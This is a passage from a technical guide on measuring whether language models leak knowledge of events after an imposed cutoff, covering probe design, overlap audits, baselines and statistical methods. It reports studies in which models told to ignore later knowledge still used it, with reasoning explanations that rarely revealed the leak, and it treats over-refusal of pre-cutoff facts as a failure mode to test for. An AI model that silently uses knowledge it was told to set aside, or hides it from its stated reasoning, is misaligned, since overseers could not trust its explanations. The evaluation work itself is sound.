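Zhang and Stadie describe their split in more detail in *TEMPO*, and it differs between their three tasks. For shares, they trained on four six-month periods between July 2020 and June 2024 and tested on December 2019 to June 2020. The test period was new, but the companies in both sets came from the S&P 500. For salaries, they trained on 1,066 contracts from the other sports, all taken from a single website, and tested on 137 basketball contracts, where the players, teams and league were new.

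For court rulings, they drew test cases from each year between 2014 and 2024. They then removed three cases from training because different proceedings that shared a party had overlapping names. A script confirmed that no case name appeared in both the training and test sets. It also found no shared combination of player and year in the salary data and no shared period in the share data. A check on names could still miss a dispute that reached two courts under different names.

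Leakage fell at least as much on salaries as on shares, whereas it should have fallen further on shares if the overlap in companies made the test much easier. With the older model, it fell from 5.4% to 2.5% of claims on shares and from 8.1% to 3.7% on salaries, a drop of 54% in both cases. With the newer model, it fell by 81% on shares and 86% on salaries. The tasks differ in other ways, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the training did not depend on familiar names. The prompts kept their training format, so these results belong in the bottom-left cell of the two-by-two test, which covers new events in a familiar template.

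#### Familiar facts in a new form

*GONE* covers the top-right cell, where the facts are familiar but the questions are new. For each fact, Dahal and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 write several kinds of question. They used only the direct questions for unlearning and held out paraphrases, inverse questions and questions that take two or three steps to answer. If the direct question asks for a country's capital, for example, the inverse gives the capital and asks for the country.

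Dahal and colleagues tested negative preference optimisation, a common unlearning method that trains a model to make the original answer less likely. The table shows their results for Llama-3-8B, where higher scores mean more complete forgetting. It also includes their own method, which adds training on neighbouring facts so that the model keeps them.

| Question about a forgotten fact | Before unlearning | Negative preference optimisation | Dahal and colleagues' method |
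|---|---|---|---|
| Direct (used in training) | 0.074 | 0.635 | 1.000 |
| Paraphrase | 0.106 | 0.595 | 1.000 |
| Several steps | 0.112 | 0.406 | 1.000 |
| Inverse | 0.096 | 0.209 | 0.725 |

In *GONE*, paraphrasing made little difference, but inverse questions recovered much of what the model seemed to have forgotten. So a "new template" can be an easy test or a hard one. A developer who only paraphrases the training questions may find almost no difference between the columns of the two-by-two test and wrongly conclude that the form of the question doesn't matter. *GONE* can't show whether the behaviour extends to new facts, because unlearning is supposed to remove only the chosen facts.

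Therefore, neither *TEMPO* nor *GONE* fills the bottom-right cell, which requires new events in a new template. The cross-template test by Ding and colleagues may fill it, but only if its events were new. Its templates also changed very little.

### An overlap audit

A planned split can still leave overlap, as the three court cases show. An audit for overlap should compare the probes with everything used in fine-tuning, but not with the pretraining text, where the events are supposed to appear.

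If each of the developer's 250 training events has four wordings, there are 1,000 training examples. With 200 probes, that makes 200,000 pairs, which is too many for a person to read. The audit therefore starts with quick automated checks on every pair, and a person then carefully reads only the pairs that look suspicious.

1. Normalise the text. Put everything in lower case, remove punctuation, write all dates in one format and give each person or organisation a single name, so that "Twitter" and "X Corp." match. Store the template separately from the question. Otherwise a shared cutoff sentence will make unrelated items look alike, while the shared template itself goes unrecorded. This step misses indirect descriptions, such as "the platform with the blue bird".

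2. Match events and dates. Give every item an event label, the date or dates of the event and a list of the people and organisations involved. Flag any pair with the same event, and any pair with a shared name and nearby dates. The checks by Zhang and Stadie on case names and on players and years are simple versions of this. A date alone can mislead, because Musk agreed to buy Twitter in April 2022 but completed the purchase in October. Matching also fails when an example mentions an event in passing and its label covers only the main subject.

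3. Match n-grams, which are runs of $n$ consecutive words or tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The model releases that Spiesberger and colleagues surveyed used runs of 10 to 20, most often 13, and 13 is also the default maximum in NVIDIA's *Downstream Task Decontamination*, the documentation for a data-cleaning tool. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes a more elaborate filter. It looks for shared runs of 8 tokens, instead of the default 5, and extends each match token by token. It then scores the overlap, giving more weight to rare runs and requiring short items to match more closely. Any training document that scores 0.85 or higher is a match.

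With these settings, a short probe such as "Who owns Twitter?" can't match anything, because three words can't contain a run of 8 or 13. The developer should compare such questions whole or use much shorter runs. The method also misses paraphrases and translations, as *K2-Horizon* acknowledges. Of the 197,149 matches that the K2 team removed, about 172,000 scored at least 0.95, so most were nearly exact copies.

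4. Search by embedding. Find the training examples whose embeddings are closest to each probe's. In the programming data that Spiesberger and colleagues searched, almost no pairs with a similarity below 0.35 were duplicates, compared with 60–85% of those above 0.8. They suggest a threshold between 0.5 and 0.6. These values depend on the embedding model and the material, so the developer should label some pairs by hand and set a new threshold.

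The search also needs to look beyond the closest match. Only 28.4% of the competition problems had a duplicate as their nearest neighbour, far fewer than had one somewhere in the nearest 100. Embeddings can also raise false alarms. "Who owns Twitter?" and "Who owns Activision?" are similar questions, but neither answer reveals the other. Embedding the underlying fact, such as "Musk bought Twitter in October 2022", is more useful here than embedding the question, but the search may still miss an event that implies the answer without stating it.

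5. Have a language model judge the flagged pairs. The useful question is whether somebody who had learned the training example would know, or could work out, the answer to the probe. Asking whether the two are similar would flag too many harmless pairs and miss some harmful ones.

Judges do worst when the overlap is only part of a longer item. The judge that Spiesberger and colleagues used missed 30.4% of such cases among competition problems and 16.5% among simple exercises. For a probe bank, the equivalent case is a long training answer that mentions Musk's ownership in one sentence, so the developer should break long answers into separate claims before the judge checks them. The judge may also lack information about events after its own training cutoff, in which case the developer should supply the source articles.

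A simpler judge is useful for general fine-tuning data, such as ordinary chats, mathematics and code. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) uses gpt-5-nano to label each example and keeps only the timeless ones, which contain no real events, real people or specific dates. The cutoff examples can't go through this filter because they have to mention dated events.

6. Have a person check the results. This person reads the pairs that the judge flagged and a sample of those that it passed. A purely random sample of unflagged pairs is weak evidence. If 300 of them contain no overlap, the true rate could still be about 1%, which would mean up to 2,000 overlapping pairs out of 200,000. It is better to take much of the sample from pairs just below the embedding threshold, or from pairs that share a name. People will still miss links that they don't know about.

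7. Remove or label. Before training, the developer can delete the training example and keep the probe. The K2 team deleted whole documents instead of just the matching text, which is sensible here too, since the rest of an example may still give away the answer. After training, deleting the example no longer helps, because the model has already learned from it. The probe should then move to the "training event" row of the two-by-two test. Weaker overlap, such as a shared person or source, may only need a label so that the developer can report those probes separately. Removing every probe with a weak link could leave a bank of obscure events that says little about the famous ones.

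8. Log every decision. The K2 team's log gives the file and line of each match. A probe bank's log should also include the check that found the pair, its score, the verdicts of the model and the person, and the version of the training data. If the developer later adds 50 training examples, only the pairs involving those examples need a new audit.

The audit is best at detecting shared events, names and wording. It won't reliably detect a shared question format or the habits of a shared writer, because these are properties of the whole collection and may not show up in any single pair. One rough check is to remove names and dates from both sets and train a simple classifier to tell training examples from probes. If the classifier can't do better than chance, the probes are probably too close in style to the training examples to count as a new format.

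## Which events should the probes ask about?

Some events can't reveal leakage, however the developer words the question, because the model never learned about them or because anyone could have predicted the outcome.

A suitable event became public on a definite date after the imposed cutoff, and its outcome was not predictable before the cutoff. Ideally, the question also had a clear earlier answer. The Twitter purchase meets all three conditions. Musk's stake became public on 4 April 2022, and the sale closed on 27 October.

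### Dating the fact

A fact's date is when people could first have checked it, so a disclosure made after the cutoff is a post-cutoff fact even if it concerns an earlier event. In April 2022, for example, Twitter admitted that it had been overcounting its daily users since 2019. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) also treats late disclosures of earlier secrets as post-cutoff information.

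Statistics need extra care because publishers revise them. Qian and colleagues score answers about US economic data against the first published value. They also undo price adjustments for later share splits to recover the prices people saw at the time. Jia (2026) built 258 monthly snapshots of the US economy from archived releases for *HindsightBench*, an audit of how models use later knowledge in dated economic tasks. Each snapshot contains only figures that were public by that month.

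For other facts, archived web pages serve the same purpose. Wikipedia keeps every past version of an article, with the time of each edit. Liu and colleagues compare a model's claims with two versions, the one closest to the cutoff and the latest one. They count a claim as leaked if only the latest version supports it, and as inaccurate but not leaked if neither does. They report that using these two versions works about as well as tracking every revision in between.

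This method can still misdate a fact. If in 2023 an editor adds a detail about 2009 to an article, a model that mentions the detail under a 2021 cutoff will appear to leak later knowledge. With only a few hundred events, the developer can check each one by hand. That means finding the earliest dated news report of the event, then reading the last archived page from before the cutoff to confirm that it gives the earlier answer and doesn't mention the later one.

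### Ruling out good forecasts

To find unpredictable events, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o pick surprising ones from Wikipedia's yearly lists for 2007 to 2022. Two people then removed any that had been predictable.

A simple rule can sometimes predict an outcome that looks hard to guess. Qian and colleagues found that repeating the previous month's value gave the right option for 47% of their numerical facts. The US Federal Reserve left interest rates unchanged in 78% of months, so always answering "unchanged" would also score well. The researchers excluded the predictable figures and gave rises, cuts and unchanged rates equal weight in the score.

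Stories that were already under way at the cutoff are also risky. By December 2021, newspapers were reporting a Russian troop build-up near Ukraine, so a model with that cutoff could reasonably forecast an invasion. To avoid a similar problem, *WorldReasoner* (2026), a test of forecasting agents, excludes any question that was already open before the model's training cutoff, even if the outcome came later. Excluding 65 such questions cut GPT-5.4's accuracy without outside evidence from 69.2% to 52.7%. A fall of that size suggests that earlier text had partly answered the excluded questions, though they may simply have been easier. The safest events for a probe bank are those whose stories began after the imposed cutoff.

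Scheduled events need a different rule. Ding and colleagues let a model mention a plan that was public at the cutoff, but not describe the event as having happened. With a 2021 cutoff, for example, a model can say that Qatar will host the 2022 World Cup but not that Argentina won it.

### Why an earlier answer helps

The date questions in Liu and colleagues' benchmark have no earlier answer, so a model that always declines gets a perfect score.

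The set of 900 historical events from Asai and colleagues has a similar problem. Each question is whether a named event has ever occurred, with a cutoff that precedes it, so the right answer is always "no". Questions such as "Who owns Twitter?" avoid this because the model has to give the earlier answer. A minority of the bank should still be events with no earlier answer, to test whether the model abstains properly.

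### The memorisation check

A model may be unable to answer questions about an event even if it happened before the model's training cutoff. Lai and Huang (2026) tested five models in *FutureBench* on 1,825 questions about events from before their stated training cutoffs. With no supporting text, DeepSeek-V3 answered 749 correctly and GPT-5.1 answered 1,422. At those rates, the developer would need about 260 to 490 candidate events to find 200 that the model can answer questions about.

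Events from the last few months before the training cutoff are poor candidates. Jia found that models' knowledge of economic outcomes stopped as much as eight months before the cutoff dates their developers stated.

1. Use the model as it was before cutoff training. Afterwards, it may decline to state a fact that it still knows. A second check after training is useful for comparison, but it shouldn't decide which events stay in the bank.

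2. Ask for the fact itself, with no imposed cutoff. Asking the model whether it knows the fact is unreliable. In tests by Qian and colleagues, GPT-5 chose the right value for 76% of the facts that a simple rule could not predict, but claimed to know only 38% of all the facts. It was right about 61% of those it said it didn't know. Qwen3-8B erred in the other direction, claiming to know 71% but getting only 36% right, when chance was about 27%.

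3. Use wordings that appear nowhere else. If the check shares a wording with a scored probe, the bank will favour events that the model happens to recall well in that wording, which could raise measured leakage. If it shares one with the training examples, a repeat of the check after training may trigger a learned refusal.

4. Repeat the question in separate conversations. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-4o recalled about 79% of their events on average, with a standard deviation of 11 percentage points. One attempt could therefore misclassify many events. Jia takes 20 answers to each question, with the model's randomness setting high enough for the answers to vary.

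5. Compare the results with chance. Jia's questions ask only which way an outcome went. Llama 3.2 3B recalled the right direction in 48% of months, no better than a coin toss, so Jia reports no knowledge cutoff for it. Repetition doesn't solve this problem, because a model may make the same lucky guess every time. An open question that asks for a name or a date is much harder to guess.

6. Sort the events using a rule set in advance. For example, the developer could ask for each fact five times in each of three wordings and count it as known if at least 12 of the 15 answers are right. Events with 3 to 11 right answers would be uncertain, and the rest would count as unknown.

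For the Twitter purchase, the question might be "Which billionaire took a social media company private in October 2022?" This would be a bad probe because it reveals most of the event, but the aim here is to find out whether the model can supply the name.

#### How the check biases the bank

Selecting known events favours famous ones, which appear more often in training text. Liu and colleagues found that better recall was associated with more leakage. The bank's leakage rate will therefore probably exceed the rate for all later events, so the developer should report it as a rate for known events.

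Models are harder to compare if each is asked only about events it knows, because they then answer different questions. Asai and colleagues kept only the factual and indirect questions that every model answered correctly without a cutoff. This makes the comparison fairer but limits it to facts that even the weakest model knows. A developer can report results for both the shared questions and each model's own set.

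A model can also fail the check and still know about an event. For example, it may be unable to produce a name but recognise it in a list of options. Some of the uncertain and unknown events are worth keeping in a separate group, partly to see whether any of them leak.

### Why direct questions are not enough

The datasets in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* show how much results depend on the way a question draws on a later event. The factual set has 675 questions about things that an event changed, such as whether TikTok is available in India. The semantic set has 303 words that are new or have gained a new meaning. The counterfactual set has 689 questions that never mention the later event but whose answers depend on it.

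To build the counterfactual set, Gao and colleagues collected more than 200 Wikipedia articles on events since 2000. They then used GPT-4o to find pairs in which one event disrupted another. In the Tokyo Olympics item, the pandemic is the disrupting event and the Games are the affected one. The model being tested could work out the scheduled year from the four-year cycle. An answer of 2021 fails even if it doesn't mention the pandemic, because the pandemic delayed the Games to that year.

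The low success rate on counterfactual questions, about 19.2% compared with 82.5% on factual and 70.0% on semantic ones, probably exaggerates their difficulty. Only a change of answer counts as success, so a model that has never heard of an event's postponement and answers 2020 both times fails the question. Gao and colleagues kept questions that at least one of three other models could answer, but the tested model may still not have known the later fact.

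Models trained to reason before answering did far better on the counterfactual questions. With the same instruction, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 72.3% of them and OpenAI's o3 on 47.8%. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which lack this training, succeeded on 15.2% and 14.4%. Gao and colleagues attribute the difference to causal reasoning, since the model has to work out which later event affects the answer and what would have happened without it.

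Simply asking a model to reason doesn't have the same effect. When Asai and colleagues told GPT-4o to think step by step, its success rate on these questions fell from 56.7% to 28.6%. They suggest that writing out the steps makes the model more likely to produce later facts. The same request barely affected gpt-oss-120b, which already reasons before answering. All these models are now old, but the results are a good reason to test a reasoning model in the mode its users will use.

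If these averages held for the developer's model, a bank of direct questions would give a failure rate of about 17.5%. Making half the questions indirect would raise it to about 49%, with no change in the model. Users ask both kinds of question, so the developer should include both and report their failure rates separately.

Indirect questions are harder to write because the earlier answer is often a forecast. One of Gao and colleagues' items asks how Nvidia's shares will perform in 2023 and gives "gradual growth" as the answer under a cutoff at the end of 2020, though other forecasts would have been just as reasonable. Another asks which country hosted the 2015 Africa Cup of Nations and, under a cutoff at the end of 2009, expects the answer Morocco, which Equatorial Guinea later replaced as host. African football's governing body only chose Morocco in January 2011, so the question had no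 right answer at the cutoff, which shows that the date of the earlier answer needs checking too.

### Varying the subject and the distance

Leakage also depends on the kind of fact. The table shows the four datasets in *ExAnte*, Liu and colleagues' benchmark. The last column gives the range of leakage rates across GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro when instructed not to use later information. These models date from 2024, so the rates are out of date, but the differences between subjects still matter for designing a bank.

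| Dataset | Task | What counts as leakage | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares (1,757 items) | Predict a price one year after the cutoff | A price within 3% of the real one | 6–44% |
| Event dates (about 300) | Date an unexpected event 30 days after the cutoff | The correct date | 5–94% |
| Wikipedia (630) | Write five facts about a topic | A fact found only in the later version of the article | 10–21% |
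| Research papers (98) | List notable papers in a field | A paper that first appeared on or after the cutoff date | 77–86% |

Part of the difference comes from the scoring, which counts a whole list of research papers as leaked if a single paper is too recent. Averaged over individual papers, leakage was about 34% for all three models. The event-date questions are also an unusual test because they reveal that the event happened. Even so, no single subject could represent the others, since Gemini had the lowest leakage on shares and by far the highest on event dates.

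Leakage usually rises as the cutoff gets closer to the event. With the same instruction, GPT-4o gave the correct date for 38.0% of events that happened a week after the cutoff, 9.5% of those a month after and 3.5% a year after. Ding and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2026 with newer models.

| Model | 1 day | 14 days | 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.60% | 13.11% | 7.19% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.00% | 11.48% | 5.23% |
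| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.00% | 41.80% | 40.52% |

The differences between models at one day could be due to chance, but the difference at 30 days is too large for that. Gemini's leakage barely fell with distance, and Gemini 1.5 Pro showed a similar pattern in the older test, with 97.7% at a week and 94.4% at a month. All three 2026 models already have successors, so a developer should repeat the measurement instead of relying on these figures.

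Liu and colleagues think models associate facts with a rough period and so can't place nearby events precisely before or after a cutoff. A simpler possible cause is that the prompt states the cutoff date, and a model that guesses a date close to it is more likely to be right if the event happened the day after the cutoff. These tests can't distinguish between the two explanations.

The effect seems smaller over longer distances. Asai and colleagues moved the cutoff back a year at a time for each of their historical events. With the basic instruction, Llama 3.3 70B's success rate rose from 67.3% with the cutoff at the end of the year before the event to 74.9% with the cutoff nine years earlier. With their best prompt, it stayed at about 90% throughout.

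In the running example, the cutoff is fixed at 31 December 2021, so the developer has to choose different events to vary the time between the cutoff and the event. Microsoft's announcement that it would buy Activision came 18 days after the cutoff, and the Twitter sale closed 300 days after it. If the model has to handle any cutoff, the developer can instead keep the event and move the cutoff, so that differences between events don't affect the comparison. Moving the cutoff only works for sudden events. Almost anyone could have predicted Twitter's new owner a week before the sale closed, because Musk had already signed an agreement to buy the company.

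A simple plan for 200 events is to take ten for each combination of five subjects, two levels of fame and two ranges of distance. Views of the relevant Wikipedia page in the month after the event are a reasonable measure of fame. Ten events are too few for a reliable rate in any one combination, but the 100 famous events can be compared with the 100 obscure ones across the same subjects and distances.

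### Events from before the cutoff

A probe bank needs events from before the model's cutoff as well as after it. The model should discuss the earlier events normally, and a bank without them can't detect a model that has become too cautious. Luo and colleagues use the same question for both periods. They ask whether the model knows about an event and in what year it happened, for events from 1700 to 2025. If the model's cutoff is 1913, a correct answer shows competence when the event is earlier and leakage when it is later.

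They kept only the 1,744 questions that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had answered correctly. This shows that the questions are answerable, but not that the tested model learned the answers. To measure over-refusal, the developer has to run the memorisation check on the earlier events too, because declining to name something the model never learned is not over-refusal.

The events from before the cutoff should match those from after it in subject and fame, and some should come from the last weeks before the cutoff. Models often place events near the cutoff on the wrong side of it, and training that reduces leakage about January 2022 could easily make a model stop discussing December 2021.

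The table gives three items for the running example. In each, the prompt states that the model's knowledge ends on 31 December 2021.

| Type | Question | Right answer | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Who owns Twitter? | Its shareholders, since it is a public company | Naming Musk (leakage) |
| Indirect | In which month should Twitter publish its results for the last quarter of 2022? | February 2023 | Answering that it won't, because it is no longer a public company (leakage) |
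| Pre-cutoff | Who replaced Jack Dorsey as Twitter's chief executive? | Parag Agrawal, in November 2021 | Declining to answer (over-refusal) |

The indirect question works like the Olympics one. Twitter published its fourth-quarter results every February until the takeover. The developer should also ask the question with no imposed cutoff. If the model still answers February 2023, it hasn't connected the takeover with the results, so giving the same answer under the cutoff is no evidence that it respects the cutoff.

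## How would a model that did not know the event answer?

If a model told to answer as of 2021 names Elon Musk as the owner of Twitter, the leak is obvious, because a model with no training data about the purchase would almost never give that name. Other probes are harder to judge because a model can sometimes predict the later answer without having seen it, as with the US interest-rate rises of 2022.

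A right answer is evidence of leakage only if a model whose training data predates the event would give it less often. Suppose the developer's model gets 70% of a set of yes-or-no probes right. That is 20 percentage points better than a coin toss. If a model trained only on data from before the events gets 62% right, the excess is only 8 points.

Developers have four main substitutes for a model that did not know the event: chance, a memory-free model (one whose training text ends before the event), the same model tested on events after its training cutoff, and a related model with an earlier training cutoff.

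### Why chance is a poor baseline

Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *Reading or Remembering?*, tested what models can do given only a date. In each of 100 questions, they named a quarter between 2000 and 2024 and asked whether US economic growth, as first published, had been above or below an annual rate of 2%.

They scored the answers by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Each answer gives a number for how strongly the model favours "above". The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen strong-growth quarter gets a higher number than a randomly chosen weak-growth quarter. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

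A version of ChronoGPT, a family of memory-free models, reached 0.64 although its training text ended in 2011. The paper presents this as the score of a model that could not know the answers. That is slightly misleading, because 47 of the 100 growth figures came out before its cutoff. On the quarters from 2012 onwards, it scored about 0.60. Versions with cutoffs in 2015 and 2019 scored higher on the quarters after their cutoffs, at 0.66 and 0.70, but there were only 37 and 21 of these quarters.

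Arunkumar and colleagues attribute this to the models' biases about dates and periods. A model may favour "above" for some years for no good reason, and since strong quarters tend to come in runs, a few lucky years can raise the score a lot. Unlucky years can also lower it. A DatedGPT model with a 2020 cutoff scored 0.33 on the 17 quarters whose results its training data could not include.

A second probe, which tested whether models could say if US interest rates rose or fell on a given date, did worse. Memory-free DatedGPT models scored 0.79 on 31 changes, while ordinary modern models scored between 0.64 and 0.95 on the full set. The researchers could not tell what the memory-free models were exploiting, so they drew no conclusions from this probe. A developer who had compared the modern models only with chance (0.5) would have reported strong memory in most of them.

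### Memory-free models as the reference

ChronoGPT has a version for every year from 1999 to 2024, each trained on text up to 31 December of that year, so the 2021 version matches the imposed cutoff in the running example. The developer can run all 200 probes on it and count how often it gives the later answer even though its training text ends before the event.

In the growth test, Arunkumar and colleagues put each question to the model version whose training text ended the year before, and these versions together scored 0.48. Seven modern open models scored between 0.66 and 0.83 on the same questions, and six were still clearly ahead after a correction for the seven comparisons. This is good evidence that the modern models have some advantage beyond guessing from dates.

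Whether memory explains the whole advantage is less clear, because the ChronoGPT models have only about 1.5 billion parameters. The 2024 version, which could have seen nearly all the outcomes, scored only 0.64. The modern models scored 0.02 to 0.19 higher, but none of these differences was statistically significant after the same correction. The one modern model of similar size scored only 0.02 higher. Larger models may remember more or may guess better. Memory seems the more likely explanation because a bare date gives a model little to reason from, but this test can't distinguish the two.

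Comparing two versions from one model family removes the difference in size. *DatedGPT* did this by having two versions rate about 61,000 company news headlines as good or bad for the share price. One was the 2024 version, and the other was the version whose training text ended the year before the headline. A one-standard-deviation increase in the rating was associated with a next-day return 0.283 percentage points higher for the earlier versions and 0.330 points higher for the 2024 version. The versions have the same design and about the same amount of training text, so later knowledge is a plausible cause of the difference. Arunkumar and colleagues found no clear effect when they compared versions of ChronoGPT, but they used only 100 questions.

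*Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* recommends comparing ChronoGPT with ordinary models of similar size. This is sensible, but it helps little with a frontier model, which may have learned far more about 2021 than a small model trained only on pre-2022 text. If the small model can't identify who ran Twitter in 2021, its failure to name Musk is weak evidence of how a model with detailed knowledge of 2021 but no knowledge of Musk's takeover would answer.

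Memory-free models also need checking. Luo and colleagues found modern library stamps and catalogue notes in scanned historical books, and fine-tuning on answers written by a modern model can also bring in later knowledge. To check a model's cutoff, they gave it descriptions of events with their years and measured how well it predicted the text. Models trained only on historical text predicted descriptions of events after their cutoffs less well, while the modern Llama 3.1 8B did about equally well throughout. A developer can run the same check on events around the end of 2021.

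A model trained on nothing about an event will often invent an answer when asked about it. For example, the 2024 version of DatedGPT made something up when asked what Claude Code is, a product released in February 2025. Some invented answers will be correct by luck. Asking about an event that never happened is another way to measure this guessing.

### The same model on later events

A developer can avoid the problem of size by using the tested model as its own reference, since its training data can't include events that happened after its training ended. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* used this comparison to test whether models can ignore information learned in training when instructed to.

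The researchers gave nine models yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and told them to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023. The number of questions is 477 in the abstract but 470 in the methods section. Most models answered 201 questions settled before April 2024, the earliest training cutoff among the nine, and up to 276 settled after January 2025, the latest cutoff, which add up to the abstract's figure.

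Each model gave a probability $p$, which the researchers scored with the Brier score,

$$B = (p - y)^2,$$

where $y$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. A forecast of 80% for something that happens scores 0.04, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

The researchers argue that models would do equally well on both groups of questions if the instruction worked perfectly. Without the instruction, the models scored about 0.11 on the earlier questions and about 0.24 on the later ones. The instruction closed 48% of this gap, leaving an average difference of about 0.07.

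When the models had to explain their forecasts, over 98% of the explanations contained no reference to later events, according to a GPT-4o check that agreed well with human judges on a small sample. The remaining gap was larger for the three reasoning models (0.097) than for the other six (0.067), even though the reasoning models' explanations referred to later events slightly less often. If the gap is leakage, someone reading a model's reasoning would miss most of it.

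### A gap can appear without any leakage

Zhang and Stadie (2026) show in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* that this kind of gap also appears when leakage is impossible. They tested each of five models only on forecasting questions settled at least 30 days after its training cutoff, then split those questions into an earlier and a later half. Four of the five models did better on the earlier half, by 0.044 to 0.061 on a scale that compares a model's Brier score with that of human forecasters. The usual before-and-after check would flag all four as leaking.

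The fifth model, MiniMax-M3, was the newest, and its questions covered only a few months. When Zhang and Stadie restricted the questions for all five models to those months, every gap fell to 0.017 or less. The gaps therefore depended on how long a period the questions covered.

The likely cause is recency. Training text that ends in December describes how an election campaign stood in December, which helps a model more with a question about January than with one about August. This advantage shrinks for later questions even if the model has memorized no outcomes. Recency and memorization therefore both make a model look better on earlier questions.

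More questions can't solve this. On events before the training cutoff, a tester observes only

$$\text{observed error} = \text{honest error} - \text{leakage},$$

where the honest error is what the model would have scored without the leaked information. Suppose the observed Brier score is 0.12. The honest error could be 0.12 with no leakage, or 0.20 with leakage of 0.08. A larger test measures the 0.12 more precisely but doesn't show how to divide it. Zhang and Stadie prove that, without further assumptions, leakage could be anything from zero to one minus the observed error, or 0.88 in this example.

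That upper limit is absurd because it requires an honest forecaster who was always certain and always wrong. If we assume that the model, without knowing the events, would do no worse than always answering 50%, the limit falls to 0.13. That still leaves a range from no leakage to enough leakage to halve the model's error.

Equal scores on material from before and after a model's cutoff do not prove that it remembers nothing. *Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to write 1,643 difficult questions based on mathematics and physics papers. Eight models scored an average of 2.2 percentage points higher on questions from papers published after their training cutoffs. But when three models had to fill in words blanked out of abstracts from the same collection, they scored 0.7 to 2.3 points lower on the later papers. The gap was 3.5 to 5.3 points for three other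 models tested on an older set of papers. Memory may help a model complete a sentence it has seen without helping it solve a problem based on the same paper, so a reference has to use the same form of question as the probe.

### Two ways to separate memory from recency

Zhang and Stadie use two standard methods from economics. Suppose the developer's model has an average Brier score of 0.12 on questions from the year before its training cutoff and 0.22 on questions from the year after. The difference of 0.10 combines the effects of recency and leakage.

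Regression discontinuity tests for a sudden jump in scores at the training cutoff. The effect of recency should fade gradually, but memory of outcomes stops where the training text ends. The developer fits one trend to the scores before the cutoff and another to the scores after it. If the first trend ends at 0.15 and the second begins at 0.19, the estimated leakage at the cutoff is the difference, 0.04.

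This method assumes that the cutoff date is right and that nothing else, such as the difficulty of the questions, changes suddenly on that date. The date is often doubtful. *FinCutBench* estimates separate dates for when a model's knowledge starts and stops declining, and if the decline is gradual, a jump will be hard to find. The jump can also be too small because the training text contains little about its own last few weeks, or because some outcomes just after the cutoff were already almost certain. The method also measures leakage only near the cutoff, while the 2022 events in the running example may be years before it.

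Difference-in-differences uses a second model, the control, whose training ended before the earliest question. Both models answer the same questions, and the control's change in score estimates how much of the tested model's change is due to recency.

| | Year before | Year after | Change | Estimated leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested model | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.10 | – |
| Well-matched control | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.05 |
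| Weak control | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.10 − 0.01 = 0.09 |

Without leakage, the tested model's first-year score would be 0.12 + 0.05 = 0.17, using the well-matched control. The control doesn't have to be as good as the tested model, but its score has to change by as much as the tested model's would without leakage. A weak control fails this condition because it makes little use of recent information, so its score barely changes. The method then counts most of the tested model's use of recent information as leakage.

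Zhang and Stadie demonstrated the problem on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. Estimated leakage was 0.020 with GPT-5 as the control and 0.055 with the much older GPT-3.5-Turbo, though neither figure was clearly different from zero. *AI and Exchange Rate Predictability* (2026) also uses GPT-3.5 as the earlier model, comparing it with GPT-4o on the period after GPT-3.5's training ended. Any difference between the two models could come from GPT-4o's greater ability as well as its later knowledge.

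The running example has the same difficulty. A related model whose training data ends before 2022 has to be very old by now. GPT-3.5-Turbo qualifies, with a training cutoff of September 2021, but Zhang and Stadie chose it as a control because it was a bad match.

### Testing the methods with planted leakage

To test whether these methods work, Zhang and Stadie deliberately created leakage. They trained two copies of a Qwen model on the same 95 million tokens of text, including invented news articles about 988 forecasting questions, except that only one copy's articles stated the outcomes. Both copies therefore gained the same recent background, but only one learned the answers. Zhang and Stadie randomly assigned each question 0, 1, 4, 16 or 64 copies of its article.

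Questions with no articles showed no leakage. The advantage from knowing the outcome rose with the number of articles, reaching 0.063 at 64 articles. At the artificial training cutoff, the copy that had learned the outcomes showed a jump of 0.052, against 0.012 for the other copy, so the method located the leakage correctly.

However, the jump was more than twice the true average benefit, which was 0.024 per question. This was partly because 83% of the planted outcomes were "no", which taught the model to lean towards "no" in general. That did little harm on the earlier questions but made the model worse on later ones, where "yes" was more common, and so widened the jump. Leakage estimates from real models could have similar errors, so a jump is better evidence that leakage exists than of how large it is.

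The experiment also supported a simple rule about which questions benefit most. Suppose memory moves a forecast a fraction $w$ of the way from the honest forecast to the true outcome. If the honest Brier score is $b_0$, the improvement is

$$b_0\,w(2-w).$$

For example, if a model with no memory of an event gives it a 40% chance and the event happens, its Brier score is 0.36. If a faint memory moves the forecast halfway to certainty, to 70%, the score falls to 0.09, a quarter of the original error. The formula predicted the results fairly well except on the hardest questions, where it overestimated leakage. It also explains why the bank should favour surprising events, since a model that would have been right anyway gains little from memory.

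Zhang and Stadie's methods showed less leakage in real models than the simple check had suggested. Five models that had looked better on earlier questions showed no clear leakage once they subtracted GPT-5's change, although the test could easily have missed effects smaller than about 0.05 to 0.10. GPT-5.5 did show a jump of 0.078 at its training cutoff when compared with forecasts that related models had made before the outcomes were known, and which therefore can't contain leakage. Only 60 of the questions came from before the cutoff, but the jump was larger than any they found at dates where no jump should exist.

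#### A diagnostic based on paraphrases

Zhang and Stadie also tried to detect leakage without a second model or a known training cutoff. They asked each question in several wordings, averaged the forecasts to get $P$, and calculated the covariance between the forecast and its remaining error, $\operatorname{Cov}(P, Y-P)$, where $Y$ is the outcome. If a partial memory has moved forecasts towards the truth but not all the way, the higher forecasts will tend to be for events that happened and will still be too low, which makes the covariance positive.

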